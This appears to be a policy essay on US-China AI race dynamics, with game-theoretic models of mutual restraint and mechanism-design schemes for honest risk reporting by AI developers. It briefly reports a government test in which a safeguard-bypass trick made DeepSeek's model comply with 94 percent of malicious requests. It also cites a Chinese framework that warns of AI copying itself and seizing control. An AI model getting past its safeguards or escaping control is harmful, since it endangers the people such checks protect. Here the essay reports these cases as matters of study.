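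A forecast that powerful AI is imminent can make restraint harder to sustain, even if it also makes people more afraid. Abraham and colleagues also study countries that choose a pace and keep to it until one of them succeeds. In that model, restraint can survive even when the advantage of winning exceeds the shared harm, provided that careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. With an advantage of 2 and a shared harm of 1, those benefits must be 0.11 greater per round if the chance of success in each round is 10 percent, and 1 greater if it is 50 percent.

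Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a safety treaty would be extremely unstable because a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently. The writer Hunter Ash argued similarly in 2026 that nuclear deterrence works because an attacked country can strike back, whereas a country that loses the AI race can't. He thought restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent.

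*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that quotes both men, shows that Ash's threshold is too high for most people who fear extinction. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of doom passes 10 percent. The threshold is 50 percent only if doom is just as bad as winning is good. It doesn't depend on how bad losing would be.

Fear of losing does affect how far each side must trust the other. With a 20 percent chance of doom in the essay's model, restraint is worthwhile if the rival is at least 44 percent likely to restrain. If losing were twice as bad as winning is good, that threshold would rise to 55 percent. Aschenbrenner and Ash are therefore right that fear of losing makes restraint harder, even where it doesn't create a prisoner's dilemma.

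The fact that countries are racing also doesn't prove that racing serves their interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and seeing another city hurry doesn't help anyone find out which.

The first game seems to fit a government that takes catastrophe seriously, and the prisoner's dilemma fits one that doesn't. If President Trump sincerely believes that the danger is a hoax, he should want to race regardless of what China does. Garekar quotes him telling reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone with his stated view doesn't need a theory about Chinese intentions to justify racing, but can use one to persuade people who are more worried than he is.

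### What Americans say about China

The argument appeared as soon as anyone proposed a pause. In April 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a six-month halt to large training runs because he thought it would benefit China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or surpasses people. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said that China was racing towards the same goal. He also advised Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military.

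In 2025 OpenAI told the Trump administration that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and Altman told the Senate that America was not ahead by a huge amount of time. When an interviewer asked Vice President Vance that May whether the United States might have to pause, he replied that China might not pause too, and that Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI labs should answer for what they create but America had to stay ahead.

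Some of these speakers say that China doesn't fear AI, others that it would race despite its fears, and others that it would sign a treaty and cheat. Published safety policies are mainly evidence about the first claim. The second is about what China would do in a situation that has never arisen, and the third depends on whether inspectors could catch violations. A speaker can switch between these claims, for example by citing evidence of Chinese ambition as if it showed that China would refuse a deal.

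Claims about the size of the American lead are also hard to reconcile. Johnson feared that a pause would let China overtake America. Two months later, Bessent said that China's efforts to build its own AI chips were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both could be right, because China can buy some foreign chips and rent others, and its software may be much closer than its hardware. But the longer America's overall lead is, the longer it could pause without losing it.

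### What China has done about AI risk

Chinese officials have considered the possibility of an AI catastrophe. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a government standards committee in September 2024, lists the possibility that future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The revised version of September 2025 added preventing loss of control to its principles and put more emphasis on the danger of AI spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

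The framework guides future standards but is not binding. China does have binding rules for AI services offered to the public. Since August 2023, companies whose services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The United States has no comparable federal requirement. But the Chinese assessments deal mainly with political content, discrimination and privacy, so they are better evidence that the Chinese government is willing to burden its companies than that it fears human extinction from AI.

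China's AI diplomacy promotes both safety and growth. Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration released its own AI plan. The Chinese plan called for risk assessment, common safety standards, and wider access to computing power, data and open-source models. It set no limit on how capable a model could become.

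Chinese companies have made promises too. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, signed the international commitments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks it could not control. Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing the safety framework it had promised, as did some Western signers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments on testing, security and transparency, but these did not include a promise to stop developing or deploying models whose risks they could not control.

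Much of what foreigners know about this activity comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that has reported regularly on the field in China since 2023. It has documented growing research on the most advanced models, new technical standards and warnings from senior officials. Concordia promotes international cooperation, so it has a reason to emphasise signs that China is a serious partner, but readers can check the public documents it cites.

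Test results are less favorable. In 2025, Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with warning levels and "red lines" for dangerous abilities. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line. But that September, American government testers reported that when they used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models they used for comparison.

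That gap is too large to dismiss just because the testers' department was promoting American AI. Weak safeguards could mean that DeepSeek doesn't care about misuse, or that it had less money and time to spend on preventing it. They are also little evidence of the Chinese government's view of a treaty, since American companies built stronger safeguards while their own government was resisting new rules.

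### How Beijing answered the calls to slow down

On September 14, 2026, Chinese officials attacked an essay in which Amodei had called two days earlier for the industry to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

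But Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and preserve the American lead. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow the country down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power.

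Their objection makes sense in the restraint game. Suppose a slowdown that leaves China permanently behind is worth only 2 to China instead of 4, while racing against a restrained America is still worth 3. China would then do best by racing whatever America did, even though it would have joined a slowdown on equal terms. China's rejection of Amodei's plan is therefore weak evidence about how it would respond to a more balanced offer.

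China was already talking to Washington about AI safety. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). At a summit in Washington on September 25, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The two governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

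Neither step requires anyone to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The two governments' announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also differ. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's State Council still called it AI. A government's account of what its rival believes or has accepted is worth checking against the rival's own.

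In November Bessent said the two countries expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That extended a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. These promises are easy to make, because neither government is likely to want to hand such decisions to a machine. But Bessent's plans to compare testing methods imply that he thinks Chinese officials care about at least some of the danger.

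The clearest Chinese statement against a slowdown came at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, where Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. His remark supports the claim that China would be reluctant to slow down, but not the claim that it ignores the risk. Johnson and Bessent take much the same position as Gao.

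### China's statements may be strategic too

A country that intends to race gets a payoff of 3 instead of 1 if its rival holds back, so it has as much reason to profess caution as a country that really means to hold back. China's warnings about losing control of AI mostly don't commit it to anything, so we can't tell from them which kind of country it is.

China also has a reason to encourage concern about AI while it is behind, since the same cap on capabilities for every country would constrain the United States first. China's calls for a global body and shared technology may win support from poorer countries whether or not Chinese leaders fear a catastrophe.

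Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. When the head of the Ministry of State Security called for a system to manage AI *anquan* risks in 2026, he could have meant runaway models, foreign spies or threats to the Communist Party's rule. A foreign reader hoping for a treaty partner may see more agreement in such statements than there is.

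Chinese commentators make claims about America that mirror American claims about China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who say that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. If that were true, an American offer of restraint would be a trick, and China would be foolish to accept it. Another Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), reports experts' warnings that America's winner-takes-all thinking encourages confrontation. The newspaper chose these experts, so their agreement doesn't show what Chinese specialists generally think.

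Some of their claims are based on fact. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met. Americans can point to Gao's speech. Each side can cite facts to support its suspicions and still be wrong about what the other would accept.

Actions that require sacrifice would be better evidence of a state's beliefs than its statements. For example, a Chinese developer could withhold a finished model because of catastrophic risk, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or Beijing could allow foreign inspectors into a data centre. A country that was racing would have to give up a lot to do the same.

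### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival's commitment to a race before, in the late 1950s, when Khrushchev's boasts fed fears of a "missile gap". American estimates show how large the error was. The table gives the number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States.

| Date | Estimate or later finding |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
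| August 1958 | Capacity to have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Found later, for 1961 | 4 |

The estimate of August 1958 described what Soviet industry could build if its leaders made missiles a priority, but politicians and journalists treated it as a forecast. Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of their first long-range missile, which was clumsy and expensive, and to wait for a better one. Anyone who infers from China's talent and factories that it will race at full speed may be making the same mistake.

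Several people and institutions gained from the error. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. The Air Force gained an argument for more missiles and bombers, which its suppliers stood to sell. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, passed alarming figures to Senator Stuart Symington, a leading critic of President Eisenhower's defence policy. Khrushchev gained too, because other countries treated the Soviet Union as stronger than it was.

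Some of those who warned of a missile gap may have believed in it, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union and analysts could not rule out missiles hidden elsewhere. Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap but would not publish the photographs, because the flights were secret. Satellite pictures largely settled the question in 1961.

The Kennedy administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though it knew that America was ahead. Khrushchev, whose weakness was now public, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference. The Soviet Union then expanded its own forces, and by 1970 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, the gap that Americans had wrongly feared in 1958. Soviet leaders had other reasons to build, including their humiliation over Cuba, so the American build-up was probably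 only part of the cause.

Long-range missiles were large enough for satellites to count. Satellites can also find data centres, but they can't show what a developer is training inside one, let alone whether a government would stop if its rival did. An error about China's intentions could therefore last longer than the mistaken belief in a missile gap did.

### How a false claim can become true

In the restraint game, suppose both states initially think the other is 60 percent likely to hold back, so both plan to do the same. Politicians in state A then announce that B will never slow down. Officials in B reasonably suspect that A is preparing its public for a race, and they lower their estimate of A's restraint to 45 percent. B now expects a payoff of 1.8 from restraint and 1.9 from racing, so it races. A year later, B's racing makes the politicians' claim look correct, although it was false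 when they made it.

Both states lose from this, since each gets 1 instead of the 4 it would have got from mutual restraint. The gains go to groups inside each country, such as a company that escapes a costly safety rule or an agency that gets a larger budget. A company might therefore profit from the claim even if its country loses.

The claim can also come true more slowly, by discouraging legislators from preparing to verify a treaty. If they are sure that China would cheat, they have little reason to fund the inspectors and monitoring equipment that could catch it. Without these tools, neither government can reassure the other that it is complying, so a treaty looks as hopeless as the legislators expected.

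Gestures can also raise expectations of restraint. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Both countries benefited from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. In the first restraint game, a gesture that raised each side's estimate of the chance that the other would show restraint from 45 to 55 percent would make restraint the better choice, but in the prisoner's dilemma no change in expectations would be enough on its own.

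Once both countries are racing, a historian can't tell from their behaviour whether the original claim correctly predicted the race or helped cause it. The historian would need Chinese records from before the American statements that show what Beijing expected Washington to do and how it planned to respond.

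## Can an agreement be designed so that parties report truthfully?

An agreement can make truthful reporting each party's best choice, but usually either money leaves the group, some parties end up worse off and would refuse to join, or some safety measures that are worth their cost never happen. Independent checks can reduce these problems when parties are hiding their costs or test results, but they help much less when a party is hiding what it believes about the risk.

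### The revelation principle

Economists call a rule incentive compatible if each party does best under it by reporting truthfully. According to the revelation principle, any outcome the parties would reach by bluffing and haggling can also be reached under an incentive compatible rule, so a designer who wants to know what is achievable can ignore all other rules.

Suppose that in a negotiation over a safety programme, a worried developer would offer to pay 25 and an unworried one would offer 10, and that a higher offer makes the programme more likely to go ahead. A clerk could instead ask each developer how worried it is and make the matching offer on its behalf. A worried developer would have no reason to lie, because if it did, the clerk would offer 10, which the developer could have offered in the negotiation but chose not to.

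The revelation principle doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but it can prove that a goal is out of reach, which is its main use. If no honest-reporting rule achieves the goal, no treaty or auction will either. *Designing the Optimal International Climate Agreement with Variability in Commitments* (McAllister and Schnakenberg, 2021) uses it this way to study a broad set of possible institutions. The argument assumes that whoever collects the reports sticks to the rules. A regulator that learned how worried a developer really was might charge it more the following year, and a developer that foresaw this would have a reason to lie.

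### The Clarke tax

The best-known incentive-compatible rule for a shared project is the Clarke tax. UCSB's *Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* explain that the government picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. A party pays a tax only if its report changed the outcome, and the tax equals the net loss that change caused everyone else.

Suppose developers A and B are again considering a joint safety programme that costs 60, which they would split equally. This time it is worth 60 to A and only 20 to B. After paying 30 each, A would gain 30 and B would lose 10. Their combined gain is 20, so the programme goes ahead. It would not have gone ahead on B's report alone. Because A's report changed the outcome, A pays a tax of 10, equal to B's loss, which leaves A with a net gain of 20.

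Neither A nor B can do better by lying. A's tax depends on B's report, so A gains nothing by exaggerating, and if A claimed a value below 40, the programme would fail and A would lose its after-tax gain of 20. To stop the programme, B would have to claim that it was worth less than nothing. Because B's report would then decide the outcome, B would owe a tax of 30, equal to A's lost gain before tax, to avoid a loss of 10.

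A's tax cannot go to B, because B could then profit by claiming that the programme was worth only 5 to it, which would raise B's apparent loss, and so A's tax, to 25. The money therefore has to leave the group, which costs the two developers half of their joint gain of 20. Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008, *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*) note that for several natural problems no rule in the wider family that includes the Clarke tax can balance its budget. They look for ways to reduce the loss by having parties report one after another.

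The other failure is that B would lose 10 by joining, so it would refuse. The agreement violates B's participation constraint, the requirement that each party be at least as well off inside the agreement as outside it. A 45–15 split would leave B ahead by 5, but whoever set the split would already need a good idea of what the programme was worth to each developer. If the split depended on the developers' reports, both would again have a reason to understate that value.

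Fryxell's *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem* shows that the Clarke tax violates an even weaker requirement, that nobody should pay if nothing gets built. If B had truly stood to lose 35, the programme would not have gone ahead and B would have owed 30 for blocking it. Fryxell proposes a variant for large populations under a government that can tax them, but there are only a few frontier developers, and no government can tax both the United States and China.

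The rule is also vulnerable to side deals. If B claimed a value of 35 instead of 20, B would lose nothing and A would avoid the tax, because the programme would go ahead even without A's report. A could pay B 5 to make this claim, and both would be better off.

### Why a cleverer rule doesn't help

Economists showed in the 1980s and in 1990 that mechanisms other than the Clarke tax also have these failures. Slechten's *Environmental agreements under asymmetric information* draws on three of their results, which all depend on the parties' right to refuse an agreement.

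In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if the possible values of a single buyer and a single seller overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary rule can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. Suppose one state wants to pay another to delay a training run. The delay is worth 10 to the buyer and would cost the seller 6, but each knows only its own figure. The simplest way to keep both honest is to charge the buyer the lowest price at which the deal could go ahead, which is 6, and pay the seller the highest, which is 10. Neither then gains by misstating its figure, but somebody else has to provide the missing 4.

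In Rafael Rob's 1989 article on pollution claims, a company that wants to build a plant must compensate each of its neighbours for the harm. Every neighbour gains by exaggerating. With a hundred neighbours, one person's inflated claim is unlikely to stop the project, so each has little reason to hold back. The claims can then add up to more than the plant is worth, even if the true harm is small. An AI developer that had to buy the consent of every country its model might endanger would face the same problem.

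George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite reached a similar conclusion about shared projects in 1990. Suppose 100 countries are considering a monitoring scheme that costs 50 per country, and each country is equally likely to value it at 30 or 90. The average value is 60, so the scheme is almost certainly worthwhile. But a single country's report will almost never decide whether it goes ahead, so a country that values it at 90 may as well report 30. Countries that value it at 30 won't pay more. The organisers can therefore raise little more than 30 from each country, and the scheme fails.

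In theory, an authority that can compel everyone to take part can get honest reports, an efficient decision and a balanced budget all at once. A national regulator can therefore use schemes that are unavailable to treaty negotiators, who cannot compel states to join. Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2012) make the same contrast for climate policy in *Solving the Global Warming Problem*, and warn against assuming that a scheme that worked for domestic firms will work for sovereign states.

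### Two countries with hidden costs

Slechten's own model shows how much it takes to stop a country from exaggerating its costs. Two countries each choose how much pollution to cut. If country *i* cuts *aᵢ*, its payoff is

(*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2 − *aᵢ*²/(2*θᵢ*)

where a higher *θ* means that the country can cut more cheaply. Each country gets half the benefit of all the cuts but bears the whole cost of its own. If left alone it cuts *θ*/2, while the efficient amount, which maximises the two countries' combined payoff, is *θ*. The table shows what happens without transfers when one country has a *θ* of 2 and the other has a *θ* of 1.

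| | Low-cost country cuts | High-cost country cuts | Low-cost country's payoff | High-cost country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Efficient cuts, both honest | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Low-cost country claims high costs | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The low-cost country gets 0.5 by telling the truth and 0.75 by lying. An honest agreement leaves it no better off than no agreement, because it does most of the safety work and shares the benefit.

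Transfers can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose each country pays 0.75 into a fund, which then pays it 0.5 for each unit it cuts. The low-cost country now gets 0.75 by telling the truth and 0.5 by lying. If each country's *θ* is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2, the fund balances on average.

High-cost countries are hard to keep in the agreement because they pay the same contribution but earn less of it back. Before learning the other's costs, a country expects *θ*/2 inside this agreement and *θ*/8 + *θ*_M/4 outside it, where *θ*_M is the average *θ*. It joins only if its *θ* is at least two thirds of the average. If *θ* ranges from 1 to 2, a country with the highest possible costs is indifferent between joining and staying out. If the range is 0.5 to 2.5, such a country expects 0.25 inside and 0.44 outside, so it refuses to join. Slechten proves that no other set of transfers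 avoids this limit. An efficient agreement is possible only if *θ* varies by no more than a third of its average in either direction, so the highest possible *θ* can be at most twice the lowest.

### Certification before the talks

If an international agency checked each country's costs before negotiations began, no country would need to be paid to report them truthfully. In Slechten's main model, two countries decide whether to accept these checks before they know their own costs. Both accept only if *θ* could vary by about 93 percent of its average in either direction, making the highest possible *θ* about 27 times the lowest. Neither accepts if it could vary by less than 91 percent.

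A certified country gives up the extra payment it might have received for being honest about low costs. When uncertainty is moderate, this payment is likely and the uncertified agreement already works fairly well, so certification adds little. As uncertainty grows, the uncertified agreement leaves more countries doing only what they would do alone. The chance of receiving the extra payment also falls, from nearly 100 percent when an efficient agreement first becomes impossible to about 52 percent when both countries start to accept certification. Certification then adds much more, and a country gives up less by accepting it.

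This leaves a wide middle range in which an efficient agreement is impossible and nobody volunteers for the checks that would make it possible. But the result depends on when countries learn their costs. If they already know them when deciding whether to accept checks, a refusal suggests that their costs are low. In a simplified version of this case, every country accepts the checks once *θ* could vary by more than 40 percent of its average. AI developers usually know much about their own costs before a regulator asks, so this version probably fits them better.

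Slechten also considers an agency that can certify only whether a country's costs are above or below average. Countries accept this more often because it reveals less about them, but the resulting agreement is often still inefficient.

### Offering a choice instead of asking a question

A designer can also learn about a party's costs from what it chooses, without asking it to report them. Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2016), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, find that simple schemes can come close to the best achievable agreement, and propose a menu with two options. A country that takes the flat option pays a fixed contribution into a fund and carries on as before. A country that takes the subsidy option pays a larger contribution but is then paid for every unit of effort. Countries that can cut emissions cheaply choose the subsidy.

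For example, suppose many countries have values of *θ* spread evenly between 1 and 2. Each keeps 65 percent of the benefit of its own effort, and all countries share the rest. The fund pays 0.35 per unit of effort, which equals the benefit to others. The fund balances and no country leaves only if the contributions are about 0.14 for the flat option and 0.52 for the subsidy option. Countries with a *θ* below 1.3 then choose the flat option. The table shows one country of each kind.

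| *θ* | Effort without an agreement | Option chosen | Effort under the agreement | Pays in | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.78 | Flat | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 1.17 | Subsidy | 1.80 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The country with a *θ* of 1.2 is as well off as it would be without an agreement, because its contribution equals what it gains from other countries' extra effort. If its contribution were any higher, it would leave. Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2012) find that it is better to set the subsidy below the full benefit to other countries, since a smaller subsidy needs smaller contributions.

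A market would do worse here. If every country had the same duty to cut and could trade it, countries with a *θ* below about 1.2 would stay out because they would have to pay too much to escape part of their duty. An AI treaty that gave every state the same tradable allowance for training models could lose members in the same way.

Whether the menu works also depends on what happens when a country refuses to join. In a working-paper version, Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013) find that the menu works if a single refusal ends the whole agreement. If the others would carry on, each country prefers to stay out and enjoy the benefits, and the agreement achieves nothing. This result assumes that each country is tiny compared with the world, so it overstates the problem for AI, where the United States or China would know that its own refusal mattered.

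Countries on the flat option may also stop paying once others have made their effort, so an organiser should collect the contributions in advance.

The transfers could be very large. *Should We Stop the COPs?* (Bourlès, Laurent-Lucchetti and Rochet, 2026) uses data from 69 countries to estimate the largest cut in carbon emissions that every country would accept voluntarily. The estimate is about 35 percent, with transfers of about $2.5 trillion a year, or 3 percent of world GDP. Those transfers would only ensure that no country is worse off, and paying countries to report truthfully would presumably cost more. There is no comparable estimate for AI in this literature.

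### One limit for everybody, unless somebody investigates

McAllister and Schnakenberg leave transfers between countries out of their model, because international organisations can rarely move large sums. In the model, an organisation asks each country how much it values being able to emit, then sets its quota. Without independent investigations, the best agreement that includes everyone gives every country the same quota. If countries that reported valuing emissions more received larger quotas, every country would report the highest value.

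Suppose ten countries share a carbon stock of 100, and each puts a weight of between 0.3 and 0.6 on its own emissions and the rest on conservation. If the organisation knew these weights, it would set quotas of between 3 and 6. Since it doesn't, it has to give every country the same quota. If countries can stay out of the agreement without penalty, that quota has to be about 9.4 to keep the most reluctant country in, and the ten countries use up 94 percent of the stock. If staying out carries a heavy penalty and the average weight is 0.45, the organisation can set the quota at 4.5.

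A heavy penalty for leaving thus makes the common limit stricter, but it doesn't make countries honest, because a country that lies and stays in avoids the penalty. With investigations, the organisation can expel countries it catches lying, so they face the penalty too. Suppose a country gains 10 from a lie if it gets away with it, and loses 200 if it is expelled. A 5 percent chance of investigation is then enough to deter lying. If expulsion means losing only 30, the chance has to be at least 25 percent. With a large enough penalty, even a small budget for investigations makes the efficient quotas possible.

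In a supplement to the article, McAllister and Schnakenberg show that countries could impose the penalty without a world government, by withholding trade cooperation from those outside the agreement. If cooperation with each of nine partners is worth 1 a year, and each year's cooperation counts for 90 percent as much as the previous year's, a country that loses all of it from next year onward loses 81 in present value. An AI agreement could similarly make access to advanced chips or large markets depend on membership.

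When penalties are weak, a strict agreement among willing parties can be better than a loose one that includes everybody. Leaving parties out is riskier for AI than for the climate, because a single reckless developer outside the treaty could endanger everyone.

Another obstacle, McAllister and Schnakenberg warn, is that an organisation that depends on the approval of powerful states may be reluctant to investigate them. The states with the most capable AI are among the most powerful. Their model also assumes that everyone can observe emissions perfectly, so the organisation can spend its whole budget on checking claims about need. An AI inspectorate would also have to check compliance.

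### What these rules would look like for AI

The table suggests an AI version of each rule. The parties could be developers or states.

| Rule | What a party would report | Who could certify it | What the transfer could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke tax | The value it places on a joint testing programme | Nobody | A tax paid to outsiders with no stake in the programme |
| Certification before talks | What a required test or delay would cost it, and its test results | A joint technical agency with access to accounts, computing records and models | Money or safety staff for parties that agree to do more |
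| Menu | Nothing, since it only picks an option | Inspectors who measure how much computing power it holds back from training | A payment for each unit held back, funded by contributions |
| Quotas with investigations | Its reasons for needing a looser limit | Inspectors who check a sample of claims | None, but a party caught lying would lose access to chips or markets |

Money is probably the safest form of payment between states. A state that lacked advanced chips would value them, but paying it in chips for its restraint would also give it the means to abandon that restraint.

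The agency should think carefully before publishing what it learns. Melnick (2024), in *Global Public Goods Provision, Information Dissemination, and Domestic Politics*, models leaders who work harder on global problems partly to show voters that they are competent. If an international organisation publishes honest reports of how willing each leader is to contribute, voters learn this directly and the leaders have less reason to work hard. Publicly certifying a government's commitment to AI safety could likewise reduce its effort. The effect would be weaker if voters cared more about results than about what kind of leader they had.

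### Investigators can't examine a belief

An inspector can time a safety test or repeat an experiment on a model, but can't observe how likely a company's leaders think a catastrophe is. Slechten finds that the main results still hold when countries hide the benefits they expect from an agreement rather than the costs, which is closer to hiding concern about AI. But certification still requires an agency that can verify those benefits. For AI, much of the benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe, and how much a developer values that depends on its own estimate of the danger.

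Inspectors could ask for internal memos that estimate the risk. But if the estimate determined how much a company had to pay, its executives would soon misstate the risk in their memos or discuss it only in person.

Most of these models also don't allow for the fact that AI developers are all estimating the same danger, so one developer's evidence can change another's estimate. A country, by contrast, learns little about its own cost of cutting emissions from another's. Suppose A thinks the joint programme would prevent a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and honestly values it at 60. If B has test results that would persuade A that the chance is 2 percent, the programme is worth 120 to A. A's report of 60 is truthful but wrong, and the Clarke tax doesn't correct it. Slechten mentions work by Kakeu and Johnson on a closer case, in which two countries face the same unknown damage and each has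 private evidence about it. In that situation, the most useful thing for AI developers to share is the evidence itself, which inspectors can check.

One advantage of overlapping evidence is that a regulator can compare reports. If three developers find that similar models can help with a cyberattack and a fourth reports that its own can't, the fourth deserves a closer look. In theory, payments based on such comparisons can remove the whole benefit of private information. Slechten cites Zvika Neeman's result that this fails if countries with the same beliefs can have different costs. Such differences are very likely among AI developers, since two companies that agree about the danger may lose quite different amounts from a delay.

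The menu avoids the need to certify beliefs, but it can't reveal them either. A developer that declines a payment for slowing down may think the danger is slight, or it may think the danger is grave but face ruin if it delays. The difference may not matter much for dividing safety burdens, because the developer would need a larger payment to slow down in either case. But it matters a great deal to a regulator trying to learn how dangerous the technology is, and that regulator would have to rely on test results instead.

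## Could scoring, bets, liability or penalties for false statements produce honest reports?

Payments for accurate forecasts could in theory make a company report its true estimate of catastrophic risk, but they would have to be enormous, and nobody could collect them after the worst outcomes. Legal penalties are easier to impose and work best against false claims about evidence and safeguards, but lawsuits can also punish a company for being candid about danger.

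### What a lie costs under the Brier score

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters so that each does best, on average, by reporting the probability it actually believes. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a regulator could charge a developer its score multiplied by a fixed sum.

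Suppose a developer privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10 percent. The table compares an honest report with an understatement.

| Reported chance | Score if there is a catastrophe | Score if there isn't | Average score the developer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0981 |

Under a quadratic scoring rule, a developer that believes the risk is 10 percent but reports 1 percent expects to lose 0.0081 of its stake, the square of the 0.09 gap. If the lie would save the developer $100 million in safety costs, the stake must exceed about $12.3 billion to deter it.

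After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no regulator to collect the penalty and no company to pay it. The developer then cares only about the penalty it would face without a catastrophe, so its best report is zero whatever it believes. With the same $12.3 billion stake, reporting 1 percent instead of 10 percent would cut its expected penalty by $110 million, on top of the $100 million it saves on safety. This problem is less serious for smaller disasters. An incident that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under California law, but the courts would still be operating.

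### Paying the believer first

A bet avoids the collection problem if the doubter pays at the start and gets money back only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if AI hasn't ended the world by then. If money earns 4 percent a year above inflation, $100 grows to about $167 by 2030, so Yudkowsky can expect to profit from the bet if he thinks the chance of doom is above roughly 17 percent.

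A similar bet could test a company that may be overstating the risk. Ignoring interest, a company that claims a 25 percent chance of catastrophe should be willing to take $75 million now and repay $100 million later if no catastrophe occurs. If it privately thinks the chance is 2 percent, it expects to repay $98 million, a loss of $23 million.

Bets can also expose understatement with less money at stake than the Brier score requires. A company that claims a 1 percent chance of catastrophe should be willing to pay 99 cents for each dollar it will receive if none occurs. If it actually believes the chance is 10 percent, it expects to lose 9 cents on each dollar, so its expected loss on a bet with a payout of just over $1.1 billion would exceed the $100 million saving.

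But someone other than the company would have to decide which side of the bet it takes. If every developer had to take the doubter's side at its own stated odds, each would overstate the risk to pay less up front. The believer's side is in effect a loan, and a company that needs cash for data centres might accept it whatever it thinks about AI. The doubter also has to trust that the company will still be solvent in ten years.

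### Questions with earlier answers

Regulators could instead score developers on nearer-term events, such as whether an AI agent will break into an outside company's network within a year. These events are likelier, so developers can understate their chances by more and lose more money by doing so. A developer that believes the chance is 30 percent but reports 3 percent loses 0.0729 of the stake, nine times as much as before, so a stake of about $1.4 billion would be enough to deter the lie.

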